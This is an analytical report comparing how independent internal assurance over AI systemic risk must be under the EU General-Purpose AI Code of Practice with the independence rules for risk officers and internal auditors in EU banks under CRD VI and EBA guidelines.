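# Independence of internal assurance over AI risk: the EU Code of Practice compared with bank and insurer rules

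## What assurance is and what makes it independent

Internal assurance is an evidence-based opinion that people inside a company give its board on whether the company's risk management is adequate and works. For years, binding European Union (EU) rules have set how independent those people must be at banks and insurers. Companies that build the most capable AI models got a voluntary counterpart in July 2025, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Code) asks the providers that have signed it (Signatories) to have someone assure their boards that they manage systemic risks properly.

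"Systemic risk" has different meanings in the AI Act and in bank supervision. In the AI Act, the EU law behind the Code, it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as the risk that a model could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. Bank supervisors use the phrase for the danger that trouble at one institution spreads until the whole financial system stops working. This report uses "systemic risk" only in the AI Act's sense and calls the other "risk to the financial system".

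### Why a board needs a second source

A board is responsible for how its company handles risk, but its non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell the board what it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board (the principal) has given a job to executives (the agents) who know far more than it does about how the job is going.

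Even an honest executive who has spent a year on a model and promised customers a launch date will tend to read an ambiguous test result generously. Directors will not learn much by asking the same executive whether the reading was generous, so they need a second source whose job does not depend on the executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett treats those accounts with caution and thinks it is hard to tell what an internal auditor would have changed, but the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows.

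EU law calls a company's top governing body its management body and gives it two functions. In its executive function, the management body runs the company, and in its supervisory function, it oversees the people who do so. Germany splits these functions between two boards, while in other countries executives and non-executives sit on one. A company could satisfy a duty to report "to the management body" by sending a memo to its chief executive, which would give the supervising directors no second source of information. That memo would not satisfy a duty to report to the management body in its supervisory function. The part-time directors with the information problem are on the supervisory side, and they are the "board" that assurance is for.

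### The three lines model

The usual way to organise a second source is the three lines model. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates them to the late 1990s or early 2000s. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors began to recommend it. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body of the internal audit profession. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (IIA, 2020) described three roles. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line provides the first with expertise, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is the internal audit function, which stands outside management and gives the board assurance about the work of the other two. In July 2026, the IIA replaced the paper with a new statement that keeps the core structure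 and has more on accountability and independence, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

Suppose the head of research at an AI company decides to train a model several times larger than its last one. His team's risk assessment concludes that the new model will not give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. He owns both that conclusion and the risk, because the decision to go ahead is his. In Schuett's version of the three lines model for AI companies, research leads like him belong to the first line, under the executives responsible for research or products.

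In the second line, the chief risk officer (CRO), the senior manager who monitors risk and challenges those who take it, reads the assessment and is unhappy with it because the research team ran its tests on the previous model without internet access or other tools, and customers will have both. The CRO asks for new tests, gets them, and tells the chief executive and the board that the risk is higher than the research team thought, though still below the company's own limit.

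The head of internal audit, whom the profession calls the chief audit executive, examines how the company reached its estimate of the weapons risk rather than making her own. She checks who picked the tests, whether anyone dropped an awkward result, whether the new tests met the CRO's objection, and whether anyone changed the limit after the results came in. She then tells the board how far it can rely on what the research head and the CRO have told it.

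The CRO tells the board how large the risk is, and the auditor tells the board whether that estimate can be trusted. An auditor may find that an alarming estimate came from a careful and honest process, in which case the board knows it has a serious problem. Or she may find that a reassuring estimate rests on tests that the model could hardly have failed. The board then knows less about the risk than it thought, but it has not learned that the risk is high. Schuett gives an example of what such an auditor might report: "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

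The CRO has the expertise and has already read everything, but his opinion on whether the process worked would partly be an opinion on himself, because he asked for changes to the assessment and accepted the result. A direct reporting line to the board helps, and regulators may insist on one, but the IIA regarded second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". Independence is a matter of degree. First-line managers also give the board assurance when they attest to their own results, and the second line adds to it. The IIA ranked internal audit's assurance highest for objectivity because auditors took no part in the work they judge. The Code's four roles follow roughly the same pattern, so the independence of the assurance depends largely on whether a Signatory gives the role to someone from the second line or the third.

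"Internal audit" also has two meanings. In corporate governance, as Schuett explains, it is a specific unit, outside management, that gives the board assurance about the company's risk management, control and governance. Elsewhere, and often in writing about AI, it is any audit by a company's own staff. A safety team that attacks its own company's model to look for weaknesses is doing an internal audit in this looser sense. But if the team reports to the head of research, the company may still have no internal audit function in the first sense.

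Schuett summarises a 2015 critique of the model by Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that second-line staff are often too close to the people making the money and lack the skill to challenge them, and that internal audit depends on the knowledge of individual auditors. Other critics say that when several people are in charge, each can assume that someone else is watching. The model is still popular. In a 2021 survey of 415 audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had implemented it, as had 96% of those at financial institutions. But Schuett, writing in 2022, could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There was some evidence for internal audit alone, including a German survey with 37 respondents in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. Perceived decline is a fairly subjective measure, and managers who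 have just been audited have reasons to report a decline.

### What independence consists of

The profession's rulebook, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on January 9, 2025 (Risk & Compliance, *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2025). It defines assurance as a statement meant to raise confidence in how an organisation governs itself and manages risk, "when compared to established criteria". Because assurance needs criteria, an auditor cannot assure a board simply that a model is safe, but she can assure it that the company ran the tests its own safety policy requires and stayed within that policy's limits. If the policy is vague, her opinion will be of little use, however independent she is.

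The IIA also distinguishes independence from objectivity, which people often confuse. Independence means that the audit function is free from conditions that could stop it from doing its work without bias. Objectivity is "an unbiased mental attitude" in the individual auditor. Either can exist without the other. An auditor whom the chief executive cannot dismiss may still be lenient with an old colleague. An engineer who works under the head of research may report every failed test truthfully until doing so would get her fired.

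Nobody can inspect a mental attitude from outside, so rules on assurance mostly concern the structure around it. An outsider could check each part of that structure by reading a charter, an employment contract or board minutes.

| Part | What to check | Position under the IIA's Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Whom does the head of assurance answer to? | The board directly; everyday administration may run through management, preferably the chief executive |
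| Appointment and dismissal | Who can hire and fire the head of assurance? | The board authorises both, with input from senior management |
| Pay | Who sets it, and does it rise with the success of the business under review? | Senior management handles it, with input from the board |
| Budget | Who decides whether there is enough money and staff? | The board approves the budget and discusses at least once a year whether resources are sufficient |
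| Access | Can the reviewers see any record, question anyone and meet the board in private? | Unrestricted access to records, people and premises; periodic meetings with the board without senior management |
| No review of one's own work | Did the reviewer recently run the activity under review? | The IIA presumes that objectivity is impaired for 12 months |
| Follow-up | Does anyone check that managers fixed the problem? | Auditors confirm the fixes; the audit head judges whether delay means that management has accepted too much risk |

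Each part blocks a different way of pressuring an auditor, so a company can have most of them and still get little out of its assurance. Suppose the auditor of the training run reports to the board and only the board can dismiss her. The head of research can still withhold the test logs for three months, and the finance chief can refuse to pay for the two machine-learning engineers she needs to interpret them. The IIA counts slow delivery of information as interference and a budget too small for the work as an undue limitation. It also requires the audit head to tell the board how a shortage of resources will affect the audit plan.

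The IIA accepts that an audit head needs a manager to approve her expenses, but it is concerned when that manager also runs an area she audits. Its example is an audit head who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which reports to the same officer. The equivalent at an AI company would be an assurance lead who works under the chief technology officer and reviews that officer's model tests.

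Pay is the weakest safeguard on the list. The board gives input, but management decides. The IIA warns against pay that depends on the opinions of the managers under audit or on the revenue growth of the activity under review, but this is guidance on good practice that auditors are not required to follow. Shares create a similar problem, because if an AI company pays its staff partly in its own stock, a finding that delays a launch could cost the auditor money.

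The ban on reviewing one's own work protects objectivity more than structural independence. It may be the hardest requirement to meet in a young field, where the people who understand a risk assessment often wrote it. A researcher who moves into internal audit cannot audit her old projects, and she is presumed biased about them for a year. An audit head who also runs another area, such as risk management, cannot give the board assurance on that area. The IIA requires the assurance to come from another source, such as an outside provider who reports independently to the board. If the extra job was temporary, a third party has to cover the area for 12 months after it ends.

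The IIA lists the duties of directors, such as approving the budget or authorising a dismissal, as "essential conditions". If the audit head agrees with the board and senior management that one of these conditions is unnecessary, she must document the reasons and what will make up for its absence. If she disagrees, she can conclude that the function does not conform to the Standards and document that for the outside assessor, who must review the function at least every five years. She cannot make the directors act, because a professional association can hold only its own members to a standard. Binding a board takes a law or a commitment that a regulator can enforce. Where an organisation has no governing body, the IIA defines "board" as whoever acts as its highest authority. That can be senior management, in which case the auditor would report to the people she audits.

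## What the EU Code asks of internal assurance

The Code is a commitment of that kind, although it is voluntary. Commitment 8 contains its rules on who inside a company handles systemic risk, covering responsibilities (Measure 8.1), resources (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3). The official version exists only in English. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

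### The four roles and who may give assurance

Measure 8.1 assigns four roles, which resemble the three lines model with the board on top. Supervisory directors oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. Executives such as the head of research own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. The fourth role is to give the supervisory directors assurance that the process is adequate.

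The measure sets a general duty to define the four responsibilities and allocate them, as suits the company's structure, across five levels: the supervisory function or another suitable independent body, the executive function, operational teams, internal assurance providers and external assurance providers. It then covers the same roles in a more detailed list. A Signatory that adheres to the whole list, "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A company that departs from the list is not automatically in breach, but it has to show in some other way that it has met the general duty.

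The general duty requires a Signatory to provide internal assurance, but external assurance only "as appropriate". Where the measure sets out the five levels, it qualifies both internal and external assurance providers, including an internal audit function, with "if available". A company without auditors must therefore still provide its board with internal assurance, but the general duty does not require it to hire auditors. It can give the task to someone at another level, and on a literal reading that could be an executive or even an operational team.

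The presumption list is more demanding and omits the qualifier "if available". A larger company assigns assurance to "a relevant party", such as a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports that party, as does external assurance where appropriate. The Code does not define "equivalent", so it is unclear whether five reviewers under the company's general counsel would qualify. The passage also requires that the Signatory's internal assurance activities "are appropriate".

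Commitment 8 relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which a company does what it thinks fit. If a board cannot rely on an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss, then protection from dismissal is arguably necessary under this definition.

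A company could argue that an appropriate measure can be based on best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers of the most capable models accept among themselves. That definition leaves out banks, so if few AI companies protect their auditors, best practice does not include that protection. But under the first recital, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, a higher standard that includes the forefront of governance as well as of research and technology. Commitment 8 does not specify which standard applies to assurance.

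Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size up, have a lighter version of the list. Their supervisory directors periodically assess the company's processes themselves, for instance by approving an assessment of its safety framework. Nobody else has to give these directors assurance, so they may rely entirely on documents that executives wrote.

The Code allows lighter rules for smaller companies because their capacity is limited. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, since a small team with enough computing power could train a very capable one. The whole list applies only "as appropriate for the systemic risks" involved, so a small company with a dangerous model might not be able to rely on the lighter rules.

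### Where the text requires independence

The strictest separation rule in Commitment 8 applies to the executive responsible for support and monitoring. Under the presumption list, this person "must not also be responsible for" core business that may produce systemic risk, such as research or product development. A head of research at a large Signatory therefore cannot also be its CRO. For SMEs and SMCs, the list requires only that at least one executive have the monitoring task and does not repeat the ban.

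The next item in the list, on the assurance provider, has no such sentence. The monitoring executive is also responsible for conducting risk assessments, and the list does not prohibit a Signatory from choosing the same executive as the "relevant party" for assurance. The CRO in the training-run example could then give the directors an opinion partly about his own work, although an audit function or its equivalent would have to support him.

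The assurance provider does have one structural safeguard, because the Code restricts who can receive its assurance. Assurance must go to the supervisory function or to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", so a memo to the chief executive is not enough. "Independent" describes the recipient here, and the Code does not specify from whom that body must be independent. A council of outside scientists would more clearly qualify than a safety committee chaired by the chief executive.

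A duty to deliver an opinion to the board also does not create a reporting line to the board. An assurance lead could work for the chief technology officer, receive her bonus from him and present to the directors once a year. Commitment 8 does not specify who appoints, pays or dismisses her. It gives her no right to meet the directors without executives present and sets no waiting period before someone who helped build the risk process may review it. The IIA's Standards address all of these points.

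Measure 8.3 mentions staff independence, but in a weaker form. It requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that people in the four roles take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". One of its seven example indicators is giving "sufficient independence" to staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk. A Signatory could point to other indicators instead, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. It is also unclear whether the independence example covers auditors, who check the work of those staff but don't assess or mitigate the risk themselves.

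Outsiders must meet a much stricter test. Under the glossary, an "independent external" person or organisation must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. They must also be free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. An employee could never meet the first condition, because a salary is a financial dependence. The second could easily apply to an employee, but the Code has no equivalent for internal assurance.

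The Code's strict definition of "independent external" may not even cover the external assurance in Measure 8.1. It applies to the outside evaluators who test models and the outside parties who review security, because the Code uses that term for both. Measure 8.1 refers only to "external assurance providers (e.g. third-party auditors)". A consultancy that earns half its income from one Signatory would not qualify as an independent evaluator of that company's models, but on the wording alone it might be able to assure the board that the company manages its risks well.

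The Code has a similar gap in protection against reprisals. Signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who test models already on the market and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For the company's own staff, non-retaliation is another of the example indicators in Measure 8.3. It concerns people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities, so it would not help an auditor who loses her job after giving the board an unwelcome opinion. The EU's whistleblower directive applies separately, and a recital preserves its obligations.

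### Resources and the yearly assessment

Measure 8.2 comes closer to the professional rules. A Signatory's management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, to everyone with one of the four roles, including the assurance provider. Computing power matters more at an AI company than at a bank because an auditor who doubts a test result may need many expensive chips to run the test again. Under the Code's wording, a Signatory that refused her the test logs or computing time would have to explain why the resources she did get were appropriate.

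The measure refers to "management bodies" without the phrase "in their supervisory function", which Measure 8.1 uses repeatedly. Executives could therefore both set the auditor's budget and carry out the oversight. At a bank-sized company, this would matter little if the directors approved the final budget, but the Code does not require them to.

Assurance under Commitment 8 concerns whether processes and measures are adequate. Measure 1.3 separately addresses whether anyone follows them. Every Signatory has a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, and must assess that Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds, which could include a serious incident, to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the Signatory's adherence to it.

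A Framework assessment has two parts. The first covers whether the processes suit the risks of the company's models, now and over the next 12 months. The second lists each time the company did not adhere to its Framework, with the reasons, and includes a remediation plan if there is a risk of it happening again. Much of this is what an internal auditor would do. But Measure 1.3 does not specify who carries out the assessment, so the team that wrote the Framework could do it. The measure also does not assign anyone to confirm that the company has carried out its remediation plan, or require the result to go to the board.

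Outsiders can at least find out who holds the assurance role. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, receives the Framework without redactions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a section on risk responsibility with the same three headings as Commitment 8. A regulator who reads such a section can then ask who could dismiss the person it names.

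### How the wording changed between drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and academics. Two of the published drafts are more useful to an auditor than the final text: the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025).

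| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording on assurance | "Independent assurance" | "Internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" | As in the third draft |
| Internal audit at larger companies | Reports directly to the supervisory directors in charge of risk oversight | "Organisationally independent" of the executive side | An audit function "or equivalent", with nothing on independence |
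| Standard for assurance work | Cites the Three Lines Model for the audit function's place in the company | Industry best practice, with the IIA's Standards as the example | "Appropriate" |
| Who receives the Framework assessment | The supervisory function | The supervisory function or another appropriate independent body, within five business days | Not specified |
| Non-retaliation against staff | Part of a commitment on whistleblowers | A commitment of its own | An example of healthy risk culture |

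The wording on the independence of internal assurance became weaker, most clearly between the third draft and the final text. The drafters removed the sentence that made the audit function organisationally independent of the executives and replaced the reference to the IIA's Standards with the word "appropriate". They also added "or equivalent" after "internal audit function" and extended the lighter rule for SMEs to SMCs as well.

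The earlier drafts were less strict than these phrases suggest, however. In the second draft, the direct reporting line was only a "potential key performance indicator". Some readers took these indicators for obligations, but the notes in the third draft explain that the drafters had never meant them that way. A company could also have easily avoided the third draft's sentence on independence. The sentence belonged to a presumption list, and the company could have got the same presumption without an organisationally independent audit function by adhering to the relevant section of any one of several outside standards, including ISO 31000, a general risk management standard.

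The final text removed that shortcut, so a company that wants the presumption has to follow the Code's own list. It also restored a check on whether companies adhere to their Frameworks, which the second draft had included and the third had dropped after providers complained of paperwork. The drafters took independence out of the passage on auditors. The final text adds a softer version to a passage on culture in Measure 8.3, which gives "sufficient independence" for risk staff as an example.

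The notes in the third draft give some reasons for the earlier changes. Some stakeholders had called the commitment on responsibilities too prescriptive, and others wanted to know which existing standards they could use. The drafters also wanted the rules to fit different kinds of organisation, so they let councils and other boards stand in for the supervisory function. They published no such notes with the final version. The chairs' statement accompanying the Code mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in general terms, but it does not explain why the drafters removed the sentence on organisational independence.

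### What force the Code has

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission promises Signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance would give them. Its list of Signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 21 do not need that chapter, because it concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that there would be between five and 15 such providers.

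A provider that does not sign the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article does not mention internal audit or assurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a provider may use any adequate method. It could therefore argue that good engineering controls are enough. A Signatory has less room for that argument because it has committed to giving its board assurance. However, according to the preamble to the third draft, adherence to the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

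The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines are for breaches of the AI Act, so a company without an independent auditor would risk one only if the AI Office could connect the lack of an auditor to a failure to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

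An auditor whose board ignores her can also report anonymously to the AI Office, which runs a channel for people who work with model providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) counts compliance staff among the channel's intended users. She can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving her name. The channel is a useful last resort, but it does not give her more standing inside the company.

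The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts, the latest from early December 2026, mentions a request about who gives the board assurance, although the AI Office could use the same power to ask for documents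 on this.

### Reading independence into Commitment 8

On October 28, 2026, the European Commission's digital policy department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist and priorities for implementing the measure. The Code requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in line with guidance from the AI Office, but the study is framed as an answer to a research question, so it may carry less weight than formal guidelines would.

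The study relies on the usual methods of EU legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a reading should leave a rule with some practical effect. These methods support different answers to whether an assurance provider must be independent.

The wording and its context favour a narrow reading. The drafters wrote "must not" for the monitoring executive but nothing similar for the assurance provider in the next item. They also deleted a sentence on organisational independence. When they wanted outside evaluators to be independent, they defined independence carefully.

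The Code's purpose and practical effect support a broader reading. According to one of its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Measure 8.1 also lists ownership and assurance as separate responsibilities, and separating them would have little effect if the head of research could assure the directors that his own risk management was adequate.

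The broader reading is more convincing on this narrow point, because a large Signatory that let its head of research assure his own work would struggle to call the arrangement "appropriate". The case is weaker against a CRO who both monitors and assures, since he does not run the business. It hardly extends to the details of employment, because purpose alone cannot settle whether directors must approve an auditor's dismissal or whether she may hold company shares.

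Related law might help with those details. In notes to the second draft, the drafters say they took the term "management body" from established usage, and they cite Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function independent of their operations and bars them from removing its head without the management body's approval. The drafters adopted the term but did not include that protection against removal. EU banking law uses the same term and has much more detailed rules on the people who report to that body.

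## Independence rules for risk officers and auditors in EU banks

EU law requires a bank to have three units, called internal control functions, that oversee the people who take its risks. The second line of the three lines model consists of risk management, under the CRO, and compliance, which checks whether the bank follows the law and its own policies. Internal audit is the third line.

Two sets of rules protect the independence of risk officers and auditors in EU banks. The binding rules are in the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, amended in 2024 by Directive (EU) 2024/1619 (CRD VI). Below the directive are guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that harmonises bank supervision. Both respond to weaknesses that the financial crisis exposed. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025)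 lists some, including risk managers who lacked authority, stature and resources, and supervisory directors who were hard to reach.

### What the directive requires

CRD VI is a directive, so it binds member states, and banks' duties come from the national laws that implement it. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1619* (2024), it entered into force on July 9, 2024, and member states had until January 10, 2026 to write it into national law. Its rules began to apply the next day, with later dates for some parts. Supervisors must require banks to meet the governance rules, and they don't have to show that a missing safeguard led to bad risk management. By contrast, the AI Office would have to show that kind of link before it could fine an AI company.

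Article 76(5), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires internal control functions that are "independent of the operational functions", the units that do the bank's business, such as lending and trading. The control functions must also have enough authority, stature, resources and access to the management body. Article 76(6) also makes them independent of the bank's executives and gives them direct access to the supervisory directors to report, raise concerns and give warnings. A chief risk officer who thinks the chief executive is playing down losses can tell the directors without asking the chief executive first.

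This access would be of little use if the chief executive could dismiss the CRO for using it. Article 76(6) therefore bars a bank from removing the head of any control function without the prior approval of the management body in its supervisory function. Because approval must come first, directors can hear the CRO's account and refuse consent before the dismissal takes effect, although the article does not require them to hear the CRO.

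Article 76(6) covers the CRO's removal but not the appointment, so executives could choose an agreeable CRO whom nobody would ever need to dismiss. Under the IIA's Standards, the board authorises both the appointment and the removal of an audit head. Article 76(6) also does not cover less visible ways of weakening a CRO, such as moving half of the CRO's staff to another department, though a bank that did this might still breach its separate duty to give the function sufficient resources.

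Article 92 of the directive ties the pay of control staff to the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business areas they control perform. A bank could reward a CRO for better stress tests, but not for growth in the loans the CRO reviews. The remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of the heads of control functions. If a bank has no such committee, its supervisory directors do so. This oversight is stronger than under the IIA's Standards, which give the board only a say in the audit head's pay.

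However, the directive still allows some link between a chief risk officer's pay and the bank's profit. Article 94 contains a general rule that performance-related pay should reflect the results of the whole bank as well as those of the individual and the unit. A chief risk officer's bonus may therefore rise in a good year for the bank, and an objection that loses the bank a lot of business could reduce it somewhat.

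The heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit must each be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the function. If a bank is too small or simple to justify a separate head, a senior person with other tasks may run risk management or compliance, provided that there is no conflict of interest and that the person has the necessary skills and time. No bank, however small, may combine internal audit with a business line or another control function.

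These rules depend on supervisory directors having some independence from the executives. CRD VI prohibits a bank's chief executive from also chairing the management body in its supervisory function. Without that rule, a chief executive who asked for the CRO's dismissal could also lead the directors' discussion of it.

### What the EBA's guidelines add

The directive does not define "independent of the operational functions", so a bank and its supervisor could easily disagree about what it means. The EBA's guidelines on internal governance from 2021 (EBA/GL/2021/05) give it a more practical meaning. The EBA reprinted them in its 2025 consultation paper, with the proposed changes marked. To count as independent under the 2021 text, a control function should meet four conditions:

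- Its staff perform no operational tasks that the function is supposed to monitor.
- It is organisationally separate from the activities it monitors.
- Its head does not work under someone who manages those activities.
- The pay of its staff is not linked to the performance of those activities and is not otherwise likely to compromise their objectivity.

A CRO who works under the head of lending would clearly fail the condition on subordination. The case is harder when the CRO works under the chief executive, who is responsible for lending along with everything else. The condition applies "notwithstanding the overall responsibility" of management body members, which seems to allow this arrangement. The guidelines also let the heads of control functions use the bank's regular reporting lines alongside their direct line to the supervisory directors, so in practice a CRO may see the chief executive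 every day and the directors once a month.

The guidelines also say that if the directors of a significant bank approve the removal of the head of a control function, the supervisor should promptly be told of the approval and the main reasons for it. A chief executive who wants to remove a stubborn CRO therefore has to persuade the directors and then give the supervisor reasons it can check, for instance by calling the CRO. This rule does not let the supervisor block the removal.

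Control functions should have enough qualified staff, suitable IT systems and access to all necessary information about business lines and subsidiaries that carry risk. A bank may hire a third party to do some of the work, taking its size and complexity into account, but the head of the function and the management body remain responsible for it. A small bank can therefore hire outside auditors while keeping a head of audit.

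Guidelines have less legal force than a directive, but the EBA's founding regulation requires banks and supervisors to make every effort to comply with them. Each national supervisor must tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to, and if not, why not. The EBA then publishes the answers. A supervisor that complies builds the guidelines into its own rules or how it supervises, so it is likely to question a bank that ignores them.

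### What a CRO can do when management disagrees

Suppose the head of lending wants to lend €500 million to a property developer, and the CRO thinks the loan would leave the bank badly exposed if property prices fell. The directive requires the risk management function to be actively involved in all material risk management decisions, so the head of lending should involve the CRO before signing the contract. If the loan counts as an exceptional transaction, the function should also assess its effect on the bank's overall risk and report to the management body before anyone decides.

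Under the 2021 guidelines, the CRO should be able to challenge decisions by managers and by the management body, and the bank should formally document the CRO's grounds. If the loan later fails, the directors and the supervisor can use that record to find out who knew about the danger. The bank should also have a stricter approval process for decisions on which the CRO has given a negative opinion. For instance, it could move the decision from a credit committee to the full executive board.

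Neither Article 76 nor the guidelines give the CRO a veto. A bank may grant him one over decisions made below the management body, such as approving a loan or setting a limit. It should then define the veto's scope, how managers can appeal and when the management body becomes involved. The executive board could still approve the property loan over his objection.

A general veto for the CRO would blur accountability for decisions, which the EBA's guidelines leave with the business units and ultimately with the management body. If the CRO could block any loan, he would become partly responsible for the bank's lending, and the head of lending could defend a bad loan by saying that the CRO had let it through. But because the CRO has no general veto, he depends on others to act on his warning. His last resort inside the bank is to go to the supervisory directors, who can question the executives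 about the loan before it is too late.

The closest banking equivalent to releasing a new AI model is approving a new product. A bank should have a written policy for such approvals, and the management body should approve that policy. Risk management and compliance should take part in each approval and assess the risks fully and objectively under a variety of scenarios. A bank should not start a new activity until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks. The risk management function can also require changes to an existing product to go through the formal process. This power would matter a great deal at an AI company, where a team might describe a much more capable model as a minor update.

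### How the auditor's protection differs

Unlike the CRO, the auditor has no part in deciding whether to make the property loan. She reviews the process later, including whether the CRO's objection reached the right people and whether anyone misclassified the loan to avoid stricter approval.

Under the directive, the risk management function helps write the bank's risk strategy, while internal audit independently reviews how effectively the bank carries it out. The EBA describes the second line as a function that "challenges and assists" the business, but wants internal audit to work "fully independently of the other lines of defence". Internal audit also reviews the CRO's function. Under the 2021 guidelines, auditors should not design specific controls or set risk limits, because they would later have to judge them. They should have access to all the bank's records, including the minutes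 of its decision-making bodies, and management should formally follow up on their recommendations.

Until CRD VI, however, the directive gave the CRO more job security than the head of internal audit. The 2013 version required supervisory directors' approval only for removing the head of risk management, and it required direct oversight of senior officers' pay only in risk management and compliance. The head of internal audit had to rely on guidelines for protection from dismissal. CRD VI extended both safeguards to risk management, compliance and internal audit. The head of internal audit now has the same job protection as the CRO and is under a stricter ban on other roles.

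Under EU banking law, the person who gives the board assurance may never hold a second job, even at a bank so small that the chief risk officer may hold one. The Code instead applies its strictest separation rule to the executive who monitors risk.

### What supervisors check

Since CRD VI, supervisors have also had a say in who heads a control function. Article 91a of the directive covers key function holders, including these heads. The bank must assess them before they start the job and periodically afterwards. They must be of good repute, act with honesty and integrity, and have enough knowledge, skills and experience. The bank must not appoint a candidate who falls short, and if someone already in the job does, it must replace them or take other steps to correct the problem.

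At large institutions, the supervisor makes its own assessment of the heads of control functions and of the chief financial officer. "Large" generally means a bank with at least €30 billion in assets, one of the three biggest in its country, or one whose failure would be a risk to the financial system. Article 91a requires member states to give supervisors the power to stop an unsuitable person from taking up the post or to have them removed later. Supervisors must also reassess someone when new facts could affect their suitability, but a contract renewal alone does not require a new assessment.

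This check makes it harder for executives to install someone incompetent or dishonest, but it is less useful against a competent, honest person who avoids conflict. Members of the management body must show "independence of mind", which the directive connects with the ability to challenge decisions. Article 91a does not list this quality among the criteria for heads of control functions. The independence of those heads comes from the structural rules in Article 76. A supervisor could consider a history of silence when judging a candidate's experience, but no criterion in the text directly addresses it.

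CRD VI also requires the EBA to issue guidelines on what good repute, honesty, integrity and sufficient knowledge mean for these posts within 24 months of its entry into force, which would be July 2026. The EBA already had suitability guidelines, shared with the European Securities and Markets Authority, and a consultation on revising them took place in 2026. The topics that Article 91a sets for the new guidance do not include independence of mind either, so the guidance may well focus more on character and expertise than on whether someone will stand up to a chief executive.

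### The draft revision of August 2025

The 2021 guidelines are older than CRD VI, so the EBA has to bring them into line with it. Where the two conflict, CRD VI takes precedence. The EBA (2025) consulted on a revised text from August 7 to November 7, 2025. It is unclear whether the EBA had adopted a final version by December 2026, so the draft shows only what the EBA proposed.

| Subject | Directive as amended by CRD VI | 2021 guidelines | August 2025 draft (proposal) |
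|---|---|---|---|
| Access to supervisory directors | Direct, for all three functions | Direct, "where necessary" | Removes "where necessary"; access arrangements go into the bank's map of duties |
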